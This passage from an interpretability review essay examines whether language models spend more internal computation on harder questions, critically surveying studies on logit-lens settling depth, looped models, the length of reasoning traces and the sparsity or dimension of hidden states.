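The researchers then used causal patching to trace when information moves between tokens. In a story about siblings, they changed one "brother" to "father", which changes the correct answer from "brother" to "uncle". While the model processed the changed story, they replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with its counterpart from the original story. If this restored the original prediction, that hidden state carried the decisive information. Patching the changed word stops working after its information has moved to other tokens, and patching the last token starts working once the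 information has reached it.

In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at a lower layer. It also began to reach the last token earlier on average, but not in stories with more varied relationships. Curth and colleagues take the results as limited evidence that pretrained models use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. However, stories with more steps also had more text. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short stories would help separate the effect of more steps from that of more text.

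The training method affects how much a model's use of its layers varies with difficulty. When the researchers retrained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on this one task, correct answers appeared in clearly later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. A method that adjusts only the attention parts avoided both problems. With this method, the logit lens showed answers at similar depths for short and long stories, though patching still indicated that the models took more layers to combine the information in longer ones.

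Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Later steps of a calculation used higher layers, particularly when training didn't require the models to predict the text of the question. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, which reuses the same layers and so can more easily apply one skill at several depths. They inspected only four examples, so the result is tentative, but it fits the suggestion by Curth and colleagues that a model for general text needs many of its layers for other work. The architecture allows models to use more layers on harder questions, but ordinary pretraining seems to produce little of this behavior.

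### Tokens that settle late

Within a single answer, some tokens settle much later than others. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, count the late ones and propose their share, the deep-thinking ratio, as a measure of effort. For each token t that the model writes, they apply the logit lens at every layer l and measure the distance D between that layer's prediction and the final one. Their distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, in bits, 1 for distributions that share no tokens. They then calculate the smallest distance so far and the settling depth c, the first layer where it is at or below a threshold g:

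smallest distance so far: D̄(t, l) = min of D(t, 1), …, D(t, l)

settling depth: c(t) = first l for which D̄(t, l) ≤ g

A token counts as deep-thinking if c(t) is at least ρL, rounded up, where L is the number of layers and ρ sets where the late layers begin. The ratio is the fraction of tokens in the answer that are deep-thinking.

Take a model with ten layers, g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, so that the late layers are 8, 9 and 10. These distances are invented for illustration:

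| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "64" after an equals sign | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 |
| "is" in mid-sentence | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |

The token "64" settles at layer 8 and counts as deep-thinking, while "is" settles at layer 3 and doesn't. The distance for "is" rises above the threshold again at layer 4, but only the first drop below it counts, so a token's prediction can still change after it settles. An answer with two deep-thinking tokens out of ten has a ratio of 0.2.

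The paper's algorithm instead puts the cut-off at (1 − ρ)L, which would be layer 2 here, so both tokens would count. The equations are probably the correct version, because the two full answers that Chen and colleagues discuss have ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%, which seem far too low for such an early cut-off.

The main experiment used g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85 and tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort each, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of contest mathematics and one set of graduate-level science, and each variant answered every question 25 times. For each variant and set, the researchers sorted the answers into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

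Answers with a higher share of late-settling tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.683. This is a modest improvement over simpler measures. Longer answers were less often correct, with an average correlation of −0.594, so preferring shorter answers gives 0.594. A measure of the model's confidence in its predictions gives 0.605.

A correlation over five points is very noisy. It has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Of the 32 correlations, 12 do, and two are negative. Binning also averages out the variation between individual answers, so the ratio could be a poor guide to any one of them. The choice of distance measure matters a great deal too. Using KL divergence instead of Jensen–Shannon changed the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 from 0.869 to −0.698.

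In a further test, Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which removes differences between questions. They sampled 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B, this scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, against 92.7% for a vote over all 48, and used about half the compute. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. A vote over a random half would show how much of the result is due to the ratio.

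The ratio may partly measure what kind of text an answer contains. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. An answer full of calculation would tend to have a higher ratio than a rambling one, even if the model treated each type of token the same way in both. Comparing the ratio with each answer's share of digits and operators would test this.

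The ratio is also a proportion, so a longer answer can have a lower ratio but more late-settling tokens. The answer with a ratio of 13.9% was wrong and ran to 27,724 tokens, about 3,850 of them late-settling. The answer with a ratio of 19.0% was right and took 3,725 tokens, about 710 of them late-settling. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B had lower ratios at higher effort settings, where it wrote more and scored better.

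These results don't contradict the flat depth scores. Csordás and colleagues measured how much layers influence later tokens and found that the upper half mainly refines the current prediction. A token settles late when this refinement changes its prediction a lot. Such tokens can be common in every answer even if average depth doesn't rise with problem difficulty. Chen and colleagues related their ratio to accuracy, not to difficulty. If the same relationship held across questions, the ones a model tends to get wrong would have lower ratios, whereas "thinking deeper about hard problems" suggests they would have higher ones.

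### When a wrong answer leads in the middle layers

Some questions are hard for people because a wrong answer is so tempting. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to look for a similar pattern in 18 language models. At each layer they calculated

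s_l = log p_l(Springfield) − log p_l(Chicago)

which is negative while Chicago is ahead. Their "change of mind" measure captures how far the model recovers from its strongest preference for the wrong answer. If s falls to −2 in the middle layers and ends at +1, the measure is 2, because it counts only the recovery up to zero. If Chicago never leads, it is 0. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead for good.

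Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, whether about capitals or about unusual animals such as the whale, which people may mistake for a fish. The decision came later for logical arguments whose conclusions clash with common beliefs and for sentences about people in jobs unusual for their gender, but the change of mind was no larger. Results were similar with the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation into vocabulary for each layer.

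The results varied with model size. On the capital-city questions, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city at every layer, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one at every layer. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 switched from the tempting city to the correct one partway through its layers. Mid-sized models generally showed the largest shifts between answers, so a question that produces a visible conflict in one model may produce none in a larger one.

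These comparisons avoid a weakness of the MATH levels, because "What is the capital of Illinois?" and "What is the capital of France?" are nearly the same question, though Paris is a far more familiar capital than Springfield. Wrong answers inflate the time to decision. If the correct answer never takes the lead, the researchers count the last layer as the time to decision, so questions that a model often gets wrong have a high average even if the model doesn't process them more slowly.

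In the second part of the study, Hu, Lepori and Franke tested the link with human difficulty more directly by comparing the models with people's accuracy and response times, and in some tasks with their keystrokes or mouse movements. They collected the data on capitals themselves and took the rest from earlier studies. Forecasts of this behaviour were often better when they used measures of how a model's predictions changed from layer to layer, as well as its final prediction. This suggests that some features of a question that slow people down also affect how the model reaches its answer, though it doesn't imply that the model does more computation on those questions.

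### Models that can vary their computation

Some designs vary the amount of computation per token. An early-exit model stops at a middle layer once a criterion is met, for example when the logit lens gives one token a high enough probability. Mixture-of-experts models such as LongCat-Flash can also vary the computation, but that alone doesn't show that harder questions receive more of it. *Inner Thinking Transformer* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that routes difficult tokens through extra steps. The paper reports better performance for a given size in models of 162 to 466 million parameters, but this doesn't show that hard questions get more steps.

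Looped models offer a more direct test. They apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can make a prediction after every loop. A small component called a gate estimates the chance e_t of stopping at loop t if the model hasn't stopped already. The overall chance of stopping at that loop is then

q_t = e_t × (1 − e₁) × … × (1 − e_{t−1})

If e₁ = 0.2 and e₂ = 0.5, then q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model stops when the running total of the q values passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this token would get two loops, since 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

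In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, allowing at most six loops. The models' learned gates made them exit later on expressions with more operations. The models received no separate input for the expression's length, so they had to infer it from the expression itself.

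A gate was unnecessary, however. In models that the researchers trained to predict well after every loop, with extra weight on the early ones, predictions for harder expressions stayed uncertain for longer. A rule that stops once the prediction is confident reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average, compared with about 3.5 when every expression got the same number. This saving is possible only because some expressions need fewer loops than others. The learned gates needed at least 2.8 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, while the confidence rule needed 1.4. Popescu and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the gate and the model together, which makes the predictions after the early loops less useful.

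It is less clear whether this carries over to ordinary questions. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped language models with up to four loops, designed to use less computation on easy inputs and more on hard ones. Popescu and colleagues report how many loops Ouro's gate used on several benchmarks, including ARC's easy and challenging sets of science questions.

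| Model | ARC-Easy, accuracy | ARC-Easy, loops | ARC-Challenge, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 82.9% | 2.72 | 59.8% | 2.65 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 87.2% | 3.68 | 66.6% | 3.38 |

Both models used slightly fewer loops on ARC-Challenge, the harder set, than on ARC-Easy. But the researchers chose the stopping threshold separately for each benchmark, and they put 8 solved examples in the prompt for ARC-Easy and 25 for ARC-Challenge. Either difference could hide a real effect of difficulty. A fairer test would use the same threshold and prompt throughout and compare loops on easy and hard questions within one benchmark.

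## Does a model's written reasoning track difficulty?

Models that reason in writing generally write more on problems that people find harder. Every extra token adds computation, so they also do more processing on those problems. But length also depends on how developers trained the model, its effort setting and whether an attempt is going badly, so long reasoning is weak evidence that the question was hard.

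A reasoning model is a language model trained, often with rewards for correct answers, to write out its reasoning before it gives a final answer. This written reasoning, or trace, normally ends with a special marker. Researchers often use the number of tokens in the trace as a measure of effort.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on the AMC problems that students found harder and less on those that the model usually solved. Both trends held at every effort setting and became stronger at higher effort.

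The researchers conclude that output length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own uncertainty. They point out that the model writes at length even on problems well within its ability. But it also fails more often on problems with long outputs, so the trends fit either explanation. Separating the two would require problems that the model solves equally often but that differ in human difficulty, and five samples per problem are too few to identify these.

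### Tokens and response times

The time people take to answer is another measure of how hard they find a question. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, compares people's response times with reasoning models' token counts on the same problems, which cover seven tasks in the published version. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most. ARC puzzles require inferring the rule by which a grid of colours changes and applying it to a new grid.

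*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within a task, DeepSeek-R1's token counts had an average correlation of 0.57 with response times, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Across the averages for the seven tasks, the correlation was 0.97.

I find the smaller number more informative, because the larger one has only seven data points and the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty. For instance, a grid puzzle has a much longer prompt than a sum, and people need time to read it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that when the task was to find the best explanation for a set of facts, item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After the researchers removed the effect of prompt length, GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still clearly followed response times.

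Hu and Wang made a more tightly controlled comparison using arithmetic problems that varied in operation, number of digits, number of terms and whether they needed a carry. Our routine sum needs a carry (7 + 5 is more than 9) and 27 + 12 doesn't, but the two prompts are equally long. Across two GPT-OSS models and three effort settings, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were significantly slower on carries when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more for carries in digits, at every effort setting. A general tendency to write at length wouldn't explain these specific differences.

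The same paper tested whether the effort setting changes the match with people. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across tasks, but changing the setting hardly affected them within each task. The arithmetic result is not very informative, because the setting also barely changed the number of tokens. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit on tokens, while training determines how a model divides them among questions.

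On harder problems, the effort setting can greatly affect the length of a model's answer. According to figures from DeepSeek in *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lengthened an answer on the AIME 2026 contest from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, although the problems were no harder.

### Long attempts that fail

A correlation across questions doesn't show what happens when attempts at the same question differ in length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed some of de Varda's data to examine this. On 400 ARC puzzles, the token counts of five reasoning models had Spearman correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 with human response times. For DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning before it answers, the correlation was −0.05.

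Wang then compared successes and failures on the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because some people stopped after only a few changes to the grid. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning questions, where models wrote about 39% more when they failed.

Each model attempted each question only once, so these results compare different models on the same question rather than repeated attempts by one model. Results were mixed on a third task, working out relations between items, and no model made more than eight errors on it.

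Even among ARC traces of similar length, the failed ones contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm". On the relational task, failed traces contained more repetition. A long trace may therefore come from a hard question, or from reasoning that went wrong on a question the model could have answered briefly.

### Is the length set in advance?

Some of what determines the length of a reasoning trace may be visible in the hidden states before the model starts writing it. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict how many reasoning tokens a model would write on a MATH problem. They used the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, when the model has processed the question but written nothing. The predictions correlated with the actual lengths at above 0.8 across models with 1.5 to 32 billion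 parameters, and predictions from later layers were better.

Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that models plan the length of their reasoning. But probes can also predict difficulty from hidden states, and harder problems lead to longer traces, so a probe could predict length fairly well from difficulty alone. The main results also lack a baseline that uses only surface features. A stricter test would check whether probes can predict differences in length between problems of the same difficulty.

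The researchers also looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls length. For each MATH level i from 2 to 5, they calculated

r_i = (average hidden state at level i) − (average hidden state at level 1)

The four vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. Some similarity was inevitable because all four calculations subtract the same level-1 average, but randomly scattered averages would give only about 0.5. The vectors also grew longer with each level, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote. Harder problems therefore shift the average hidden state further in nearly the same direction.

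Sheng and colleagues then steered the models with the mean of these vectors, at strengths (λ) from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative values shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, but left the length of the final answer unchanged. Moderate positive values lengthened the reasoning and raised accuracy slightly. On AIME 2024, for example, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 50.4% to 55.0%, a gain of between one and two problems out of 30.

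Much of the effect seems to come from the marker that ends the reasoning. Steering with a negative λ made this marker more likely, and a positive λ made it less likely. The probabilities of the other tokens the researchers checked changed much less.

This is better evidence that models use information about difficulty than Lugoloobi and Russell's steering experiment, where any disturbance that stopped the model repeating itself might have helped. Here the reasoning gets longer or shorter while the final answer stays the same length. The vector could still represent something that accompanies difficulty in the MATH dataset, such as subject matter. Sheng and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, so other families may behave differently.

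The direction might carry an estimate that changes as the reasoning proceeds, since the results don't show that a model sets a total length and keeps to it. *DyCon* (2026) supports this possibility. It uses the hidden states for individual reasoning steps to estimate how much reasoning remains, on the view that a problem becomes easier after a productive step and harder after a confusing one.

### More steps or different steps?

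A longer trace might contain more of the same work or a different mix of work. To study the mix, researchers have borrowed a scheme that Alan Schoenfeld developed in the 1980s from recordings of people thinking aloud while solving mathematics problems. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) applies it to traces, using GPT-5 to label them at scale. The adapted scheme has eight types of step: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor and answer. In the olympiad problem, noticing that the three totals fit a special pattern would count as analysis, and dividing 96 by 3/2 as implementation.

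*Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this scheme to predict whether SAT mathematics questions were labelled easy, medium or hard. The traces came from two reasoning models under four prompts, three of which told the model to work at a particular level of ability. The table shows how often a predictor chose the right label when given different kinds of information.

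| Information available to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 55.3% |
| Text of the question | 60.9% |
| Types of step | 62.8% |
| Text and length | 67.0% |
| Text, length, types of step and transitions between them | 73.0% |

The rise from 67% to 73% suggests that the mixture and order of steps carry information about difficulty that length and wording do not. In the fitted predictor, harder questions were associated with a larger share of implementation steps, smaller shares of reading, planning and verifying, and more moves back and forth between analysis and implementation.

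Part of this change in shares follows from the length of the traces. A model needs to read a question only about once, so reading takes up a smaller share of a longer trace. Longer traces also contain more transitions. The larger share of implementation is more informative, because the extra work could equally have been planning or checking.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found the opposite change. Its "applying" category, which roughly corresponds to implementation, made up about 47% of the middle of traces on the easy GSM8K problems and about 40% on a harder version. The share fell most steeply on MATH500. The two studies used different questions, models and labels, any of which might explain the disagreement. Both found that the mix of steps varies with difficulty, but I wouldn't generalise about which steps become more common.

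Labels based on the text also can't reliably show which steps the answer depends on. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a step could be removed. Probes on the model's activations were right at least 80% of the time, while predictors that used the step's word counts or text embeddings did only moderately well.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers used a method based on activations to decide which steps counted as removable, which may favour probes on activations. The successful probes also used activations that were computed with the preceding text. When the researchers computed activations for a step without its context, probes on those activations did only moderately well too. Some of the advantage therefore comes from context, and a text-only predictor given the whole trace might narrow the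 gap.

### Redundant text and training habits

If many steps can be removed, a token count overstates how much reasoning an answer needs. Discounting long or late steps can't correct the count, because *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found no correlation between a step's importance and its length or position.

Experiments that shorten reasoning traces confirm that some of the text is unnecessary. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". This cut about 1,000 tokens per response, with little loss of accuracy at any level of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues used steering to shorten the reasoning on the easiest MATH500 problems without reducing accuracy.

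*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt that used full reasoning against several attempts that used none. On two sets of mathematical proofs, the attempts without reasoning solved slightly more problems with about a quarter of the tokens. The comparison relied on a program that could recognise a correct proof among the attempts, and without one a user wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

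Models can also write more on the easier of two tasks. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and square the result, even though it was less accurate on the combined task.

Training can change the length of a trace without much changing its mix of steps. The method in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) shortened traces but left the shares of the eight step types almost the same, while other shortening methods changed the shares substantially. Training can also weaken the link between trace length and how hard people find a problem. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but the average correlation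 between trace length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

Token counts can therefore indicate how much computation a model performs, but not how much a question requires. A fair comparison of the olympiad problem with the routine sum would use one model at one effort setting, sample several answers to each, and separate the correct answers from the failures. Even then, a difference in length wouldn't show whether the hidden states behind each token differ in form between the two problems.

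## Does the overall pattern of activation change as questions get harder?

The overall pattern of activation does change on average as questions get harder, but the change is small for any single question and hard to separate from differences in length and format. In several models, the last hidden state before the answer is slightly more concentrated when the question is harder. A model's hidden states spread over more directions while it writes its answer to a harder question.

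A trained probe can pick up anything that correlates with difficulty in its training examples. Researchers can avoid this by summarising the hidden states with a fixed formula instead, but such a formula discards most of the information in those states.

### Concentration, effective dimension and intrinsic dimension

Top-k energy measures how concentrated a single hidden state is:

top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

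"Largest" refers to absolute value. With the top quarter of coordinates, the state (3, 1, 1, 1) scores 9 / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. The state (2, 2, 2, 2) scores 4/16 = 0.25, the lowest possible value. Doubling every coordinate changes neither score. A state with a high score is sparse, and one with a low score is dense.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and researchers usually take the top 5% or 10%. If the coordinates were random numbers from a bell curve, the top 5% would hold about 28% of the energy and the top 10% about 44%. Effective rank is a related measure that falls as the energy becomes more concentrated. To calculate it, researchers treat each coordinate's share of the energy as a probability and use the entropy of those probabilities to estimate what fraction of the coordinates is in use. The result is 1 for (2, 2, 2, 2) and about 0.58 for (3, 1, 1, 1).

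The effective dimension of a set of states, pictured as a cloud of points, is the number of directions needed to cover a chosen share of the variance, often 95%. Principal component analysis finds these directions, starting with the one in which the cloud varies most, then the perpendicular one with the most remaining variation, and so on. If a cloud varies in three directions, with variances of 6, 3 and 1, the first two cover 90% of the total, so reaching 95% takes all three.

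Intrinsic dimension also describes a set, but it allows for curvature. A rolled-up sheet of paper extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) explains several ways to estimate intrinsic dimension. One of them, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

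Estimating intrinsic dimension requires many points. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applies the TwoNN estimator to batches of 10,000 hidden states, each from the last token of a different 100-word text. The states have more than 3,500 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension is orders of magnitude lower at every layer and peaks in the middle layers.

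Sparse states don't always form a low-dimensional set. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) each have only one nonzero value, but together they span four dimensions. Dense states can also form a low-dimensional set, as (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3, 3) do, since they have no zeros but all lie on one line.

### Four ways to make a question harder

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026; accepted at NeurIPS) measured the hidden state at the final prompt token after the final layer. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters and Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion, and varied difficulty in four ways.

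| Kind of difficulty | Easier version | Harder version | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics level | Problems with low ratings | Problems with high ratings | Topic, notation, length |
| Answer options | 10 options | 15 or 20 options | Length, available answer letters |
| Conflicting context | An accurate statement | The same statement with a key term or number replaced | The correct reply |
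| Context length | 8,000 tokens of background | Up to 64,000 tokens | Length |

The extra answer options were plausible variants of existing ones, for instance with a sign flipped or a unit changed. One of the conflicting statements was that an equation sets nine expressions equal rather than two. In the context-length test, the question stayed the same while the surrounding text grew.

In all four comparisons, the harder version produced a sparser last hidden state. Adding answer options had this effect in nearly all of the 14 academic subjects. With conflicting context, the top-5% energy in Qwen2.5-3B rose by about 0.06, and larger models also had sparser states. Jin and colleagues take the agreement between such different tests as evidence of a general relationship.

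### From five averages to single problems

On MATH-500, which has five difficulty levels, sparsity in Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation above 0.89 with difficulty. This correlation uses the average sparsity at each level, so individual problems within a level may still vary a great deal.

The researchers also sampled 10,000 problems from DeepMath, whose ratings run from about 1 to 10, and compared each problem's rating with its own hidden state. For the same model, they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance if there were no relationship. With so many problems, even a weak correlation produces a tiny one. The usual test statistic is

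t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and n the number of problems. A correlation of 0.23 gives t ≈ 23.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁹.

For the smaller models, Jin and colleagues report correlations between difficulty and top-10% energy of 0.13 (Qwen2.5-3B) and 0.27 (Qwen2.5-1.5B). Difficulty therefore accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in sparsity. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the sparser state about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

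The strong correlation on MATH-500 could reflect an equally weak effect in single problems. Each level has about 100 problems, so averaging within each level removes most of the variation between problems. If the correlation across single problems were 0.23, the correlation across the five level averages would be about 0.92. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual examples and becomes clear only across a dataset.

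Trained probes reach much higher raw correlations with DeepMath ratings. Lee and colleagues, who trained such probes, also plotted Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states for these problems in a few dimensions. Hard problems seemed to cluster together, but the difficulty levels were hard to tell apart, so little information about difficulty is visible in the overall shape of the states.

Jin and colleagues also tried to use sparsity to improve a model's answers. Their method picks worked examples for the prompt that resemble the new problem in both wording and level of sparsity. With it, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for an existing way of choosing examples. The difference is seven problems out of 500, and some of it may come from matching the wording. Testing examples chosen by wording alone would show how much matching sparsity adds.

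### The coming answer and the format of the prompt

The model converts the last hidden state directly into probabilities for the next token, so the sparsity of that state may depend on which token comes next, or on how certain the prediction is, rather than on the question's difficulty. The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. When the background text got longer, sparsity hardly changed in the middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. On DeepMath, the correlation for top-10% energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.27 at the last layer and −0.09 at layer 8.

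Jin and colleagues suggest that the effect appears late because the model consolidates its reasoning there. But Qwen2.5-7B's next-token predictions also tend to have higher entropy on harder DeepMath problems, so sparsity could change with difficulty only because it changes with entropy.

The token the model is about to produce is a particular problem in the test of conflicting context. The paper's example prompt is a true-or-false question about whether a statement is correct. If the researchers used this prompt throughout, the correct reply was "True" for accurate statements and "False" for altered ones, so the two groups of hidden states would come just before different words. The possible replies also change when answer options are added, from the letters A–J to A–T.

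One could control for the next token by comparing only easy and hard questions that the model is about to answer with the same letter, with the same probability. If the model's states were still sparser on the hard questions, the next token couldn't explain the difference.

The format of the prompt also has a large effect. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside, placing different text before the question. The top-5% energy was 0.57 after a true sentence about bananas, 0.58 after one about the capital of Canada, 0.60 after a false sentence about bananas and 0.76 after the single word "Promotion".

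A stray word doesn't make the question about mangoes much harder, yet it raised the energy about seven times as much as the false sentence did. Jin and colleagues interpret the stray word as the input least like the model's training text. If so, the result reflects novelty, or perhaps format, since the stray word replaces a full sentence. The comparison between the true and false sentences is better controlled because only one word changes, but their energies differ by only about 0.03. The researchers also found less stable patterns when they let the models write out their reasoning, which again suggests that the prompt matters.

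Harder mathematics problems could have sparser states partly because they are longer. Sparsity rose with length in the test with background text, and *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that language models generally fail more often on mathematics problems with longer statements or longer reference solutions. But length can't be the only cause, because "Promotion" shortened the prompt and still made the state sparser.

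### A small model trained on invented facts

Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts to find out where the pattern comes from. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Q5 P3 Q8". Hidden rules generate some facts from others, much as Tom must be Ann's uncle if he is her mother's brother. The models learned to predict the next character in the text of these facts.

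The researchers then tested three kinds of fact. The easy ones came from the training data, while the medium and hard ones were new. Medium facts followed from rules with at least three steps, and hard facts from rules with one or two. The short rules were harder because they applied more widely, so a question often had several valid answers. The table gives the top-5% energy, as a percentage, after 2,500 training steps.

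| Model size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion parameters | 26.11 | 26.03 | 26.26 |
| 0.17 billion parameters | 27.64 | 27.58 | 27.76 |
| 1.34 billion parameters | 29.60 | 29.75 | 30.11 |

Only the largest model had energies in the expected order. Its accuracy was 81% on the easy facts, 63% on the medium ones and 38% on the hard ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is learned and appears only in a model with enough capacity and training. But the difference in energy between easy and hard facts is half a percentage point, compared with six points for conflicting context in Qwen2.5-3B. The medium and hard facts were both new to the model, so the difference between them may reflect ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity.

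The researchers also tracked the largest model through 5,000 training steps, using a fixed set of training facts. The top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 by step 1,300, while accuracy climbed from near chance to above 60%. The energy then fell to about 0.278 as accuracy settled at around 75%. Jin and colleagues infer that the model first selects a few useful features and later spreads what it has learned over many. On this view, unfamiliar inputs have sparser states than familiar ones because the model hasn't finished learning them.

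However, the states were just as dense before training, when the model knew nothing. The energies at the start and end of training were both close to the 0.28 expected for random numbers drawn from a bell curve. So a dense state can't be a general sign of familiarity. Density could still distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs within one trained model, but the experiment found only the half-point difference there. Showing the model some facts ten times as often as others would test the role of familiarity more directly.

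The paper's mathematical explanation doesn't match the experiment well either. It attributes the early increase in sparsity to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step, but according to the paper's appendix, the small models were trained without weight decay. The derivation is also about the average size of the coordinates, which can fall while their concentration stays the same. For example, halving every coordinate of (3, 1, 1, 1) halves the average size but leaves the top-quarter energy at 0.75.

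### The path of a written answer

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, studied the hidden states that follow the prompt. As a model writes, each token adds one hidden state at a given layer, and together these form a path. The researchers subtract the path's average state from each state h_t and calculate the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) × sum of (h_t − average)(h_t − average)ᵀ

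where n is the number of tokens. The eigenvalues of C, ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ …, are the variances along the principal directions. The effective dimension is the smallest k for which

(ν₁ + … + ν_k) / (sum of all ν) ≥ 0.95

The researchers used 43 problems from the lowest level of MATH-500 and 43 from the highest. Three Qwen2.5 models wrote three answers to each problem, with a limit of 1,200 tokens. The researchers measured the models' internal states three-quarters of the way up the layers. The AUROC in the table measures how well effective dimension separates hard problems from easy ones.

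| Model | Easy solved | Hard solved | Effective dimension, easy | Effective dimension, hard | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 64% | 12% | 133 | 186 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 85% | 17% | 127 | 206 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 48% | 155 | 285 | 0.96 |

The separation is far clearer than for sparsity, partly because the study left out the three middle levels. Answer length is a more serious problem, because a path with n states can vary in at most n − 1 directions. A longer answer therefore has room for a higher effective dimension even if the model processes each token in the same way. Answers to hard problems did tend to be longer. The 7B model reached the token limit in 16% of its answers to hard problems and in none of its answers to easy ones.

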